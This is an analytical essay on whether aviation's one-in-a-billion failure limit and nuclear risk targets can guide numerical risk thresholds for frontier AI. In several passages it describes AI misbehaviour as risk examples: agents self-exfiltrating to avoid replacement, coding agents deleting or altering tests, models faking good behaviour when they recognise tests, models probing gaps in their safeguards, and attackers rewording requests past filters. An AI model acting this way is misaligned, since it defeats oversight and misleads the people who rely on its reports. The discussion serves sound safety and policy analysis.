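A limit on one way of causing harm should be stricter than a limit on many ways combined. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with American rocket launches. The FAA used to set three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. Similarly, the British regulators' target of 10^-7 for all of an aircraft's systems became 10^-9 for each catastrophic failure condition.

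The period of time matters too. Aviation's limit of 10^-9 looks a thousand times stricter than the 10^-6 that the British nuclear regulator considers "broadly acceptable" for the death of a member of the public. But the aviation limit is per flight hour and the nuclear one is per year. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit on one catastrophic failure condition is:

10^-9 × 3,000 = 3 × 10^-6 per year

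This is three times the "broadly acceptable" nuclear level, but well below the 10^-4 that the nuclear regulator calls unacceptable. The apparent gap between the industries comes from the units. The comparison does not show which industry is stricter, because the harms differ and an aircraft has more than one failure condition. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover 12 months, but they note that a biological weapon could take several years to develop, so a yearly limit might miss some of the harm.

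Other industries also have rules for accidents much larger than an air crash, which aviation's severity scale does not distinguish. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the number of deaths:

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch nuclear limit per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-5 |
| 100 | 10^-7 |
| 1,000 | 10^-9 |
| 10,000 | 10^-11 |

Under this rule, a harm a thousand times larger must be a million times less likely. Regulators disagree on such limits, however. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year, depending on the industry and country. A limit borrowed for AI can therefore differ by a factor of up to 100,000 depending on which one is copied.

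### What the repeated sentence leaves out

Koessler and colleagues give one in a billion per flight hour as the highest acceptable probability for failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing". They cite the FAA's 1988 circular, which was still in force at the time. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) repeat the sentence on aviation almost word for word, with credit. They also repeat the British nuclear example next to it, but mention only "the risk of death" and omit that the limit protects members of the public. The OECD's account of a workshop at the 2025 AI Action Summit, where the one-in-a-billion figure drew objections, also cites the aviation sentence.

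The GovAI researchers may not have brought the comparison into AI policy. The number had been in FAA guidance since 1982, and anyone writing about AI could have found it there. Behrens and Özcan may have taken it from somewhere else, since their wording is different. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, they write that the FAA keeps the probability of "critical system failures" below one in a billion flight hours, which is vaguer because it does not define "critical".

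Most importantly, the sentence omits that the limit applies to each failure condition separately. A reader could easily take one in a billion as the limit for all such conditions together, which would be a hundred times stricter than the British target. In a footnote elsewhere in their paper, Ziosi and colleagues write that the FAA sets "the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents". They give no number there, but the FAA says its probability values are not accident-rate goals.

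This omission matters when someone tries to choose a number for AI. By the GovAI researchers' reasoning, a limit should depend on how many dangers it covers, so nobody can sensibly apply 10^-9 to AI without knowing that it covers only one. The omission does not weaken the general case for risk thresholds, which only requires that other industries have them.

Leaving out that the number is guidance does less harm, because Koessler and colleagues write only that the probability "should not" exceed the limit, and in practice the FAA expects manufacturers of new and complex systems to meet it. Including this detail would even have supported their argument, because the FAA treats a calculated probability as part of the evidence and generally not as enough by itself, which is close to how they think AI developers should use risk estimates.

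The ban on catastrophic single failures matters more to anyone who wants to copy aviation. A reader who doesn't know about it may think that a manufacturer only has to show a low enough probability of failure. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies consider redundancy and fail-safe design when they set capability thresholds, but they do not mention that aviation requires such design alongside its probability limit.

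Ziosi and colleagues separately mention the ban on single failures as an example of a safety goal, and cite the FAA's 2024 rule for it. They write that no single failure shall cause loss of life, but the rule is weaker. It bans only single failures that would cause catastrophic conditions, which involve at least two deaths.

The paper also cites the 1988 circular for the 10^-9 figure, although the FAA cancelled that circular in August 2024 and the paper's reference list marks it as cancelled. This has little effect on the argument because the new circular has the same number. But the quoted description of the harm is out of date. A fault that killed two people would now normally count as catastrophic even if the aircraft could still fly and land.

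### Two surveys that borrow more than the number

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, considered aviation alongside healthcare, nuclear energy and chemical manufacturing in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, and found "no one-size-fits-all approach" to setting acceptable limits. Some harms follow directly from an accident, as when a chemical spill makes people ill, whereas the danger from an AI model may come from its knowledge or capabilities. For deliberate misuse, they cite the FAA's checks for weaknesses in access control, staff screening and protection against unauthorised activity. This example is useful because the 10^-9 calculation excludes sabotage.

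They are more doubtful than the GovAI researchers about using probability estimates to set thresholds. They argue that such estimates may give only a very broad range for rare or new kinds of catastrophe. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For example, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might set the limit halfway to a human expert's ability. The margin is larger because the developer cannot withdraw the model after publication.

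Raman and colleagues also discuss how to treat uncertainty in tests of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Suppose the limit is an increase of five percentage points in the success rate, and a test finds an increase of four, with a confidence interval from one to nine. The average is within the limit but the upper end of the interval exceeds it, so they want the developer to do more testing with a larger sample.

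Choosing what to compare the risk with is also difficult. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk. But if each developer compares its new model with the models already available, every increase may look small while the total risk keeps growing. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and Ziosi and colleagues share the concern. Aviation's limit avoids the problem because it does not loosen when other aircraft become more dangerous.

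Behrens and Özcan focused more on who sets the limits. They compared civil nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they stay within it. Inspectors then check more than once. AI, by contrast, relied mainly on companies governing themselves, with loosely defined limits and no continuous outside oversight.

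The form of the limits varies much more than the division of responsibility. American nuclear regulators require operators to keep the risk of reactor core damage below 10^-4 per reactor-year. British nuclear regulators rely less on such numbers and ask operators to show that further safety measures would cost far more than they were worth. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits to patients. The survey therefore supports government limits on AI better than it supports a limit of any particular size or form.

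The paper's account of oversight is somewhat idealised, at least for aviation. The FAA delegated approval of safety documents for MCAS to Boeing employees, who worked from a faulty assessment. A law can make the government formally responsible for safety while the company still does most of the checking. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate checks to developers, because developers know far more about their models than anyone outside.

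### Whether anyone has adopted a numerical limit

As of December 2026, no law or company framework appears to have set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic harm from AI. The best evidence is from April, when Ziosi and colleagues reported that developers mostly used capability thresholds to decide whether a risk was acceptable. Their survey would not capture later changes, but in November OpenAI's approach still depended on reviewers' judgement of its safeguards. Researchers have proposed such limits, including in a framework from the organisation SaferAI.

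OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that it defined them by what a model could do. They count Google's 2018 promise not to deploy AI likely to cause overall harm as a real risk threshold, though a very vague one. Companies also tend to judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they often had no stated way of deciding whether the total risk was acceptable. Aviation's limit has the same weakness because it applies to each failure condition separately.

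Governments have been slow to supply the numbers. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds before the next summit, in France. The numerical threshold in the EU's AI Act measures the computing power used to train a model, rather than how likely the model is to cause harm. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. A US executive order had a similar threshold of 10^26 until the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

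The AI Act also requires developers to consider the severity and probability of risks, but, like the aviation rule, it sets no number for the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. Developers who follow the EU's guidance, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, define acceptable risk and leave a margin of safety. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code allows developers to express their estimates as scores, categories or probabilities. One of the code's examples pairs a probability of "X-Y%" with damage of "X-Y EUR", leaving developers to fill in the numbers.

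## The 2025 AI Action Summit workshop: objections to copying the figure

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in France, a workshop on thresholds for frontier AI was held by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and the AI unit of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office, SaferAI, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The OECD's account does not name individual speakers.

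A section of the account headed "Beware the analogy" starts from the one-in-a-billion figure and explains why participants thought a similar limit would be hard to set for AI. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Their risks are also hard to estimate because they are general-purpose, so the same model might help with a school essay and manage a company's servers. Others at the workshop replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

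The shortage of data is worse for some risks than for others. Participants warned against applying one standard to every kind of risk, because cybercrime is an established problem while the risks of AI acting autonomously are newer.

### Nuclear safety goals before there were data

The nuclear reply is historically correct. In 1950 the committee that reviewed the safety of American reactors was worried about the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. It said its concerns would be settled by proof that the chance of a disaster was only one in a million (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*), but nobody could provide that proof. In 1953 General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to break a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions and estimate the likelihood of each. Within eight months the company realised it could not get realistic results, according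 to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

Later estimates were no better. A government study in 1957 found that a major accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Some experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would encourage the belief that one could be found. When the study was updated in 1965, one estimate based on limited operating data allowed for a major accident every 500 years of operation. Another gave probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-16. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000,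 and the commission's staff considered them useless.

American regulators relied on distance instead. The committee's formula for the empty zone around a reactor was:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts therefore needed five miles. The committee said it was this cautious because it knew so little. Later, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), it advised against putting numerical site criteria in federal regulations because choosing a site was still largely a matter of judgement. Nuclear experts had doubts about numerical criteria when their industry was young, much as AI experts do now.

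Canada offers better support for the reply. After an accident at a research reactor in 1952, Ernest Siddall compared the deaths that society accepted from other large industries. In 1954 he proposed a limit of one death per hundred years for a large nuclear plant, a figure that included an arbitrary safety factor of ten. Boyd (2008), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, describes how George Laurence, a senior nuclear scientist, combined this with an American estimate that a major release of radioactive material could kill 1,000 people:

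(1 death ÷ 100 years) ÷ 1,000 deaths = 10^-5 major releases per reactor-year

Canada's first power reactor did not start up until 1962, eight years after Siddall's proposal.

Nobody could check a rate of 10^-5 by waiting for accidents, so the Canadians divided the plant into three parts and set a limit for each. The equipment for normal operation could have one dangerous fault every three years. The protective devices could be out of action for 0.3 percent of the time, or about one day a year, and so could the containment. If the three parts failed independently, the rate at which all of them failed together would be:

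1/3 × 0.003 × 0.003 = 3 × 10^-6 per year

In the 1960s, Boyd explained in *Containment and Siting Requirements in Canada* that regulators chose these limits partly because operators could confirm them by observation within a few years. He admitted that there was not yet enough experience to know whether the containment could meet its limit.

This is a more useful precedent for AI than aviation's 10^-9 limit. A developer cannot test whether all its safeguards together fail once in a billion uses, but it can test whether a monitor misses more than three in 1,000 attempted attacks. It would still have to show that the model, the monitor and the human reviewers do not fail for the same reason. Reactor designers also had the advantage of working with ordinary parts such as pipes and pressure vessels, so Boyd could draw on "experience in other fields" to argue that a large pipe would burst far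 less often than once every three years. The internal workings of a trained model have no comparable history in other industries.

In the United States, engineers lacked usable data and accepted methods until the late 1960s, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Around then, regulatory staff adopted an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident and one in ten million for any single scenario. Like the British regulators who worked on Concorde, they had divided an overall target among its possible causes. Wellock calls these goals unverifiable because confirming them would have taken generations of operating experience. Estimates also still varied widely. For a scenario in which a reactor fails to shut down in an emergency, General Electric claimed odds of less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one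 in 100 and one in 10,000.

The first full study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, appeared in draft in 1974. It put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, about sixty times the one in a million that experts had long assumed for a meltdown. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, rather than from the large pipe breaks that designers had focused on. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had understated the uncertainties. Two months later a small loss of coolant led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

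The nuclear reply therefore supports discussing AI thresholds now and attempting the estimates, since the attempt can uncover neglected dangers, but it gives little reason to trust the first numbers. When American experts were assuming one in a million, regulators also required physical barriers and distance to protect the public, rather than depending on that figure.

### Base rates, failure modes and stable behaviour

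*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) raises a broader objection. The paper is about alignment, the problem of keeping the goals and behaviour of very capable AI systems acceptable to people. Navaie cites aviation's figure as "a motivating analogy, not ... a computational target", because alignment lacks three things that a numerical limit needs.

Frontier AI lacks base rates, or records of how often something has happened in comparable cases. Suppose a developer wants to know how likely an AI agent is to copy itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced. The developer has no large population of similar agents, used in similar conditions, in which to count such attempts.

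Alignment also lacks well-defined failure modes. An aircraft's elevators can stop working, jam or move without a command, and engineers can work through that list. A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests or alter the software that reports the results instead of repairing the program. Engineers can add each trick they think of to a fault tree, but they can't know that the list is complete. Navaie argues that the possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish the overall probability of failure.

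The remaining gap is that frontier models lack stable behaviour. A failure rate is useful only if it stays roughly the same after someone measures it. A model's refusal rate for dangerous requests could change within weeks if the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools, or if users find and share a way around its safeguards. A capable model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Navaie warns that an apparent pass could then be evidence of deception.

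Aviation has gaps too, notably in its software, but AI is much worse on all three counts. Navaie concludes that a specific probability target is premature, which is reasonable for general-purpose models. He keeps another principle from aviation, that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

Part of the data shortage may come from researchers' own habits. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie classified the papers himself. If the pattern holds, the field could improve its data by repeating measurements it already has.

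### A refinery engineer's view

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, reached a harsher conclusion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI more capable than people, published it in a series in which staff give their own views. The engineer writes that the largest single risk oil and gas companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Engineers usually estimate such risks from years of records and detailed models of how accidents happen, but AI companies have benchmarks instead.

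The engineer nevertheless judged that a mature industry would already have halted work, citing a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The engineer acknowledged that this is a total for the whole field, whereas industrial assessments usually give a yearly risk for one operation.

Showing that a risk is below one in a billion takes very strong evidence, but rough evidence may be enough to show that a risk is too high if the estimate exceeds the limit by a factor of thousands. But the estimate here is only an opinion. The nuclear experts' estimate of one in a million was also an opinion, and if Rasmussen's team was right, it was too low by a factor of about sixty. AI experts could be just as wrong, in either direction.

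The review is more convincing about what companies should disclose. Refinery managers normally see an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned safety measures. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published one for its work, and thought companies should explain what risk they were accepting and why they believed their estimate. Such an estimate would be uncertain, but outsiders could at least challenge its assumptions.

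The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which aviation calls latent. AI developers sometimes test models in situations where the model has a reason to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass those tests, they may teach it to conceal deception better, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Recorded incidents could then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

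### New systems and modified ones

Manufacturers also put new equipment on aircraft before it has a service record, and the FAA then asks for extra caution. Under its circular, a system counts as "conventional" only if its function, technology and intended use all closely resemble those of approved systems in common use. By the same test, a model with a good record as a chatbot would not be conventional as the controller of a power grid, even if the developer had not changed it.

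Early American rules for siting reactors also restricted new designs more tightly. A text in the NRC's files calls for more conservative criteria for novel, unproven designs and says this should put them on more isolated sites. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to start with fewer users, fewer permissions and less dangerous tasks, then relax the limits as evidence accumulated.

The FAA has also dealt with a version of the general-purpose problem. Brakes can fail in such varied circumstances that the agency considers it impossible to determine the frequency and outcome in a structured way. It therefore exempts certain single brake failures from the probability rule. Under a separate rule, one such failure can at most double the aircraft's braking distance. A developer could similarly limit the damage an AI agent can do, without having to predict every request, by capping how much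 money it can spend or how many computers it can reach.

Changes to an approved aircraft need an assessment too, and the FAA's circular has a separate chapter on them. The 737 MAX showed the danger of changing a design before updating the analysis. AI companies change their products much more often, and repeating a full assessment for every small update would be slow, so they could instead check each update against the assumptions in their safety case. New training, new tools or a new group of users might invalidate one of those assumptions, while changing a button's colour probably would not.

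### Deliberate misuse

The FAA's definition of an "external event" excludes sabotage, so a manufacturer accounts for a bird hitting an engine but not for a passenger with a bomb. Separate rules and methods cover protection against attacks, and the FAA's circular lists three industry standards on aircraft system security among its related documents.

An invented example shows why the usual calculation doesn't work for an attacker. Suppose that an AI company has three filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that a request gets past all three is:

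10^-3 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-9

Unlike a bird, which does not look for an aircraft's weakest engine, an attacker can try thousands of wordings until one defeats all three filters, then reuse it and share it with others. For those people, the chance of success may be close to one, even though the figure looks exactly like aviation's limit.

Aviation's figure is therefore no guide to the risk that someone uses a model to develop a biological weapon. It is more relevant to accidents, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records. A model that works against its own operators falls between the two. It might search for gaps in its safeguards as an attacker would, so engineers could not treat its failures as random, even though no outsider had sabotaged it.

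### Incidents and tests in 2026

The workshop took place more than a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers now have a real case of this kind to investigate, but to estimate a failure rate they also need to know how long comparable agents ran without causing a similar incident.

A million copies of a model running continuously would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks, whereas the world's airliners would need about ten years at the 2025 rate of flying. AI data might not stay scarce for as long as reactor data did if companies record their incidents, count the hours consistently, and keep the system stable enough for old data to remain relevant. OpenAI stopped relying on isolation alone after the July breach, so even a precise rate from before then would not describe its current arrangements.

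Frequencies from tests have a different problem, which the nuclear industry met in the 1960s. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the American reactor safety committee, estimated that emergency shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. Faults that required a shutdown typically happened at each plant every year. With 1,000 reactors and one such fault a year at each, he could turn the failure frequency into a rate:

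1/1,000 × 1 per year × 1,000 reactors = 1 failed shutdown per year

He could do this only because he knew how often reactors needed to shut down. AI testers usually do not know how often ordinary use creates the situation they are testing. Suppose a government institute finds that a model attacks a forbidden target in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The rate in ordinary use is 3 × 10^-8 per task if the same situation arises once in ten million tasks, but 3 × 10^-4, or ten thousand times higher, if it arises once in 1,000.

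The 30 percent figure may also be wrong for real use. It would be too high if testers switched off some safeguards or chose a situation in which they expected trouble, and too low if the model recognised the simulation and behaved better than usual. Even so, a developer with this result should add the attack to its list of failure conditions and assume that the model will attempt it whenever the situation arises, so something other than the model's own restraint would have to stop it.

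## Comparisons between aviation's limit and the risk of human extinction

AI developers cannot yet measure how often their models will do serious damage, but some company leaders have guessed that the chance of an outright disaster is 10 percent or more. Several writers compare such guesses with the limits in aviation and other industries, and conclude that AI companies are taking a risk no regulator would allow.

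### The argument and its sources

Society demands very low failure probabilities where an accident could kill at most a few hundred people. The argument is that extinction would be far worse, so people should accept a lower probability of it, or at least no higher one. Yet many experts and company heads put the probability of extinction from AI at several percent or more. If they are anywhere near right, the risk is intolerable by standards that society already applies.

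*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects official limits for aircraft, buildings, dams, car brakes, rockets, reactors and carcinogens. American design targets for homes and offices allow an annual probability of failure of about 3 in 100,000 to 7 in 10 million, depending on the type of failure. The post's author thinks many people are too comfortable with probabilities of extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. He or she does not propose 10^-9 as a limit for AI, and does not want regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

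The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes a similar comparison on its page *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*. The page uses the American accident record instead of the certification limit, which avoids the mistake of treating 10^-9 as a crash rate. Over two decades there was about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours, or 5 × 10^-8 per hour. The page also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think this estimate is far too optimistic, and that even these numbers are "insane".

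*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses the one-in-a-billion figure to argue that nobody can make highly capable AI safe. As AI becomes more powerful, it can do more harm, so Yao expects society to demand a lower error rate, of one in a billion or less. Yao puts aviation's safety at only about 99.9999 percent after a century of learning from crashes, and therefore calls it a fantasy to expect more from a general-purpose AI.

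The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, has given a yearly figure for the risk of extinction that people would accept. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, in which he put the figure closer to 1 in 100 million, comparable to the risk from asteroids. He added that nothing AI companies had said suggested their own risk was anywhere near that low.

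### Estimates and limits in the same unit

Estimates of extinction risk cover different periods or events. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) combines estimates of AI risk separately for ten years, for fifty years and for a single event, such as the invention of a dangerous system. The usual shorthand, "p(doom)", typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). Aviation's limit of 10^-9 covers one failure condition during one hour of flight. These figures measure different things, so it means nothing that a 1 percent chance of extinction is ten million times larger than one in a billion.

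A fairer comparison uses one person's risk of death in one year. Suppose a passenger flies 20 hours a year on aircraft that just meet the British target of 10^-7 per hour for all systems together, and that everyone on board dies if a catastrophic failure occurs:

20 × 10^-7 = 2 × 10^-6 per year

This is 2 in a million. A 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so the gap is:

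10^-3 ÷ (2 × 10^-6) = 500

The American accident record gives a similar result. At a rate of 5 × 10^-8 per hour, the passenger's risk from all causes is at most 1 in a million a year, and the gap is a factor of about 1,000.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which estimate is used and the period it covers. The table below converts several estimates, counting 75 years to the end of the century. Growiec and Prettner report the two lowest, one from "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and one from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance below 0.01 percent.

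| Chance of extinction | Approximate chance per year | Compared with the passenger's 2 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent over ten years | 1 in 35 | 14,000 times |
| 10 percent by 2100 | 1 in 700 | 700 times |
| 1 percent over ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 500 times |
| 1 percent by 2100 | 1 in 7,500 | 67 times |
| 0.38 percent by 2100 (superforecasters) | 1 in 20,000 | 25 times |
| 0.01 percent by 2100 (LeCun's upper limit) | 1 in 750,000 | 0.7 times |

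The supplement's quotation from Amodei gives no time period for his 10 to 25 percent, so the figure could fall anywhere from the second row to the first. It also covers outcomes other than extinction.

The unit rebuttal is right that nobody should divide an extinction estimate by 10^-9, and correcting the units removes most of the apparent gap, but not all of it. Any estimate above about 0.015 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 implies a larger yearly risk to each person than the British target allowed aircraft systems to impose on an occasional passenger. For estimates of 1 percent or more, the risk is tens to thousands of times larger. This part of the argument holds if the estimates deserve to be taken seriously.

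The gap would narrow further if the comparison used a pilot. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year on the same aircraft has an annual risk of 90 in a million, about one-eleventh of a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Aviation tolerates this risk for pilots, who accept it as part of their job.

The comparison also leaves out most of what makes extinction worse. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the annual probability that a single person dies, from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. The factor of 500 is a ratio of individual risks only. Individual risk can be the same whether a thousand people die separately or in one accident, but regulators in several industries set stricter limits for the single accident.

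### One in a billion for a model with a billion users

The choice of unit matters even more if someone wants to apply 10^-9 to AI directly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one model serves all of them and that each uses it for an hour a week:

1.2 billion × 52 ≈ 62 billion hours of use per year

62 billion × 10^-9 ≈ 62 catastrophes per year

If the limit applies to each hour on the calendar instead, the result is:

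24 × 365 × 10^-9 ≈ 9 × 10^-6 per year

That is about 9 in a million a year. The two results differ by a factor of seven million, which is the average number of people using the model at any moment. Other units give other answers:

| Unit for the 10^-9 limit | Units per year | Catastrophes allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of use | 62 billion | 62 |
| Decision, at 1,000 a second | 32 billion | 32 |
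| Calendar hour | 8,760 | 9 in a million |
| Release of a new model, at four a year | 4 | 4 in a billion |

The row for decisions uses Yao's example of an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second. If it failed once in a billion decisions, it would fail about every 11.6 days. Yao describes each of these failures as catastrophic, but the paper defines an alignment error as any harmful output and a catastrophe as harm above a critical level. If only one error in a million crossed that level, the same AI would cause a catastrophe about once in 30,000 years. The example shows that one in a billion can be a weak limit for a fast system, but it doesn't show how often such a system would cause a disaster.

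A limit per hour works reasonably well in aviation partly because people fly so little. The world's airliners flew about 97 million hours in 2025, less than a six-hundredth of the assumed use of the model. Someone who wanted to copy aviation could start from its definition of "extremely improbable" instead of the number. The invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft had an expected 0.09 occurrences of each failure condition over its life. If the model stays in use for two years, or about 125 billion hours, the same expectation requires:

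0.09 ÷ (125 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^-13 per hour of use

This is about 1,400 times stricter than 10^-9, although it expresses the same aim.

Hours of use are a sensible unit for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or an agent deleting a hospital's records. They make less sense for a danger that arises once, such as thieves copying the model or the model escaping its developer's control before public release. A limit per year or per release would fit those cases better. A regulator would also have to decide how large a catastrophe the limit covers. For a product that a billion people use, sixty-two accidents a year might be tolerable if each killed two people, but not if each killed thousands.

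### Lower limits for larger disasters

Aviation has a single limit for accidents that kill two people and those that kill 400, and a regulator who copied it unchanged would apply it to extinction too. The usual alternative is to lower the permitted frequency as the number of deaths rises. Yao gives the general rule:

F × N^α ≤ k

F is the frequency of an accident, N the number of deaths, k a constant, and α an exponent of at least 1. With α = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. With α = 2, as in the Dutch nuclear limit, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer.

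If aviation's limit for two deaths is scaled in this way to a population of 8 billion, with α = 1, the limit becomes:

10^-9 × 2 ÷ (8 × 10^9) = 2.5 × 10^-19 per hour

Applied to each calendar hour, that is about 2 × 10^-15 per year. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Kent reached a similar number from a British limit on radiation. He was writing about fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth. British policy allowed a yearly risk of at most one in a million for events that would kill about five people. Kent scaled this to the world population at the time and got about 10^-15 per year.

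Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Starting point | Scaling | Limit for extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 10^-9 per calendar hour | None | 9 × 10^-6 |
| Aviation, 400 deaths | Inverse | 4 × 10^-13 |
| Aviation, two deaths | Inverse | 2 × 10^-15 |
| British radiation limit, about five deaths (Kent) | Inverse | 10^-15 |
| British radiation limit, counting future lives (Kent) | Inverse | 10^-22 |
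| Aviation, two deaths | Inverse square | 5 × 10^-25 |

Aviation's rules give no basis for choosing among these, because the industry does not scale its limit for catastrophes by the number of deaths.

Kent defended inverse scaling by converting small probabilities of extinction into expected deaths. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth in ten years was below 2 × 10^-8, and described this as safe. With 6 billion people alive, that bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. By Kent's method, a 1 percent chance of extinction today corresponds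 to 80 million expected deaths.

Kent's method assumes that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Many people would agree, and some would say this understates the loss, because extinction also ends everything that future people would have done. Kent estimated that about 10^17 people might live over the Earth's remaining billion years. Counting them makes extinction ten million times worse and lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year. He thought future lives should count, but conceded it is hard to say who would suffer the loss if those people never existed. A person who doesn't think killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone has little reason to accept the stricter limit.

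Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year avoids this question by using a natural risk as its standard. It is ten million times looser than Kent's, and by Kent's method it allows 80 expected deaths a year. Kent estimated about the same yearly chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, but he opposed using it as a standard because an unavoidable danger does not normally justify adding an avoidable one, and because people may eventually be able to deflect asteroids. He admitted that many thoughtful people find the standard reasonable.

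### Benefits and consent

A limit based only on deaths ignores what people gain by taking the risk. The LessWrong post responds that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could stop. This addresses the claim that people need AI to survive, but not the more common claim that AI would make them much richer or healthier.

Even aviation's standards may be too strict once the benefits of flying are counted. If Anyone Builds It concedes, in a footnote to its supplement, that society might gain from relaxing some requirements, such as those for pilot training and reserve fuel. Flights would be cheaper, more people would fly instead of driving, and fewer people might die overall. If so, society's demand for a very low failure rate does not prove that the rate is right.

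Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, calculated how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The planner compares welfare without transformative AI, W₀, with welfare if AI takes over the economy and serves human interests, W₁. If the AI instead kills everyone at once with probability p, expected welfare is (1 − p) × W₁. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

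p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

In one of their examples, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year. The answer then depends almost entirely on θ, a measure of risk aversion that also determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45 percent |
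| 1.5 | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent |

(Their text gives the third value as 0.0028 percent, but the table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) When θ is above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can make up for a large chance of losing the future. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals' risk aversion support them, but they warn that nobody knows whether those studies apply to extinction.

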